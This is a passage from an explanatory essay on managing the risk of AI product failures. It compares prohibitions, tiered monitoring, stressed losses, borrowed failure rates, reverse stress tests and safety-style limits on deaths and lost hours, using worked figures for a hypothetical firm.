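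If the company in this example takes the prohibition literally, it could keep a useful agent off the market over mistaken refunds that it could easily afford. No number of tests can show that the failure rate is zero, and establishing at the 95% confidence level that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests in a row without a failure. Prohibitions make more sense for harms that nobody can repair afterwards, such as deaths or the release of medical records.

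A company also can't use prohibitions to divide a limited budget among several failures it has prohibited. R-BED instead assigns failures to four monitoring tiers, partly by rating the gravity of each consequence and the breadth of exposure from 1 to 4. These ratings work much like a risk matrix. The catastrophe would always be in one of the top two tiers, however good the firm's safeguards were. If the firm puts the ten wasted minutes in the lowest class of consequence, as most people probably would, that failure can't rise above the third tier, even with 50 million users affected and $167 million of harm.

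Srivastava doesn't claim that R-BED improves decisions, and nobody has tested it in practice. Keeping the records up to date would take an unknown amount of staff time. Staff could also manipulate ratings as easily as they could an exposure figure, for example by calling an irreversible harm reversible to avoid the stricter rules.

### Asking what the worst case would cost

For every high-consequence failure, even one with a low expected loss, R-BED requires at least one stressed loss, its term for a scenario estimate without a probability. For the data leak, the firm might assume that criminals obtain the records of all 50 million users and that it has to pay each user 20, or 1 billion in total. A board that saw only the expected loss of 2 million might not keep enough cash to survive such a leak.

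However, stressed losses alone don't help a board decide how much to spend on prevention. The firm would lose everything in the catastrophe or if an asteroid hit its headquarters and data centres, and without probabilities the two look equally urgent. Somebody also has to decide which scenarios are plausible, and a manager who considers the catastrophe far-fetched can leave it out. The board will then know no more about it than if it had relied on past records.

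In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) suggests borrowing probabilities from similar technology. To model an AI system that picks goods in a warehouse, an analyst could start with the failure rates of ordinary warehouse robots, add a small chance of an extreme failure, and revise both estimates as records of the AI system accumulate.

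Suppose an ordinary fault costs 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 of the AI system's faults costs 50 million instead, the average cost of a fault is about 60,000. If only 1 in 10,000 does, the average is about 15,000. The robots' records account for about 10,000 in both cases, and the rest comes from the analyst's guess about extreme failures. The method is therefore much more useful for ordinary faults than for disasters, although it at least makes the analyst write the guess down.

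In a reverse stress test, managers suppose that the firm has failed and work out what could have caused it. British regulators have required banks to do this for years. The example firm's managers would look for anything that could cost it 50 billion, or 1,000 per user. They might think of the catastrophe, a leak of bank details followed by widespread fraud, or a flaw so serious that several governments banned the product. None of these needs to have happened before, so the exercise avoids the main gap in the loss records.

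Power makes a related proposal in *The risk management of nothing* (2009), which criticises companies for managing risk by documenting controls that auditors can check. Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* summarises Power's alternative, in which people from different parts of an organisation discuss the consequences of a possible decision or event. Power expects this to be uncomfortable, whereas filling in forms reassures people that they are dealing with risk. The discussions also take up senior staff's time, and they are hard to audit because two groups could reach different conclusions from the same starting point.

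A reverse stress test also misses any harm that the firm would survive. If an accident killed 1,000 people and the firm paid the American value of a statistical life for each, it would owe $13.7 billion and still have more than $36 billion left. The test would miss the wasted minutes too. To find such harms, managers would have to start with the damage to other people and ask what could kill 1,000 people or waste 8 million hours of users' time.

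### Limits on deaths, hours and people affected

Regulators of dangerous industries sometimes set limits on deaths without converting them into money. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The guideline is meant for industrial sites, not AI models, but the example firm could adopt it voluntarily. A power failure across a continent would probably kill far more than 50 people, so the firm's chance of 1 in 1,000 would be five times the limit. The three safeguards that were worth buying for society, but not for the firm, would reduce the chance to 1 in 8,000, which is within the limit.

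A limit on the risk to each person works less well when a flaw poses a small risk to many people. The Health and Safety Executive regards a 1 in a million yearly risk of death to an individual as broadly acceptable. The medical flaw described earlier adds only 1 in 10 million to each user's risk, so it would easily meet that standard while killing five users a year on average. The firm would also need a limit on total deaths.

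The firm could set similar limits for lesser harms. If it allowed no known flaw to waste more than 1 million hours of users' time a year, the ten-minute flaw would waste about eight times the limit, and nobody would have to decide what an hour is worth. But engineers could get around the limit by reporting the flaw as nine smaller ones. The firm would also have to measure how much time users lose, which might mean monitoring them more closely than they would like.

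A limit gives a firm no reason to do better once the firm has met it. After three safeguards against the catastrophe, a fourth would still save society $62.5 million a year. If engineers cut its cost from $100 million to $10 million, a firm that also calculated the social expected loss would buy it, but one that looked only at the limit would not.

Limits on deaths from rare disasters also depend on estimates of probability. Engineers at a chemical plant can calculate these from the failure records of valves and pumps. An AI developer has no comparable records for a model that might disable a power grid, so it can't show that the yearly chance is 1 in 8,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If it had to meet the limit to release the model, it would have the same reason as the German banks to produce a low estimate.
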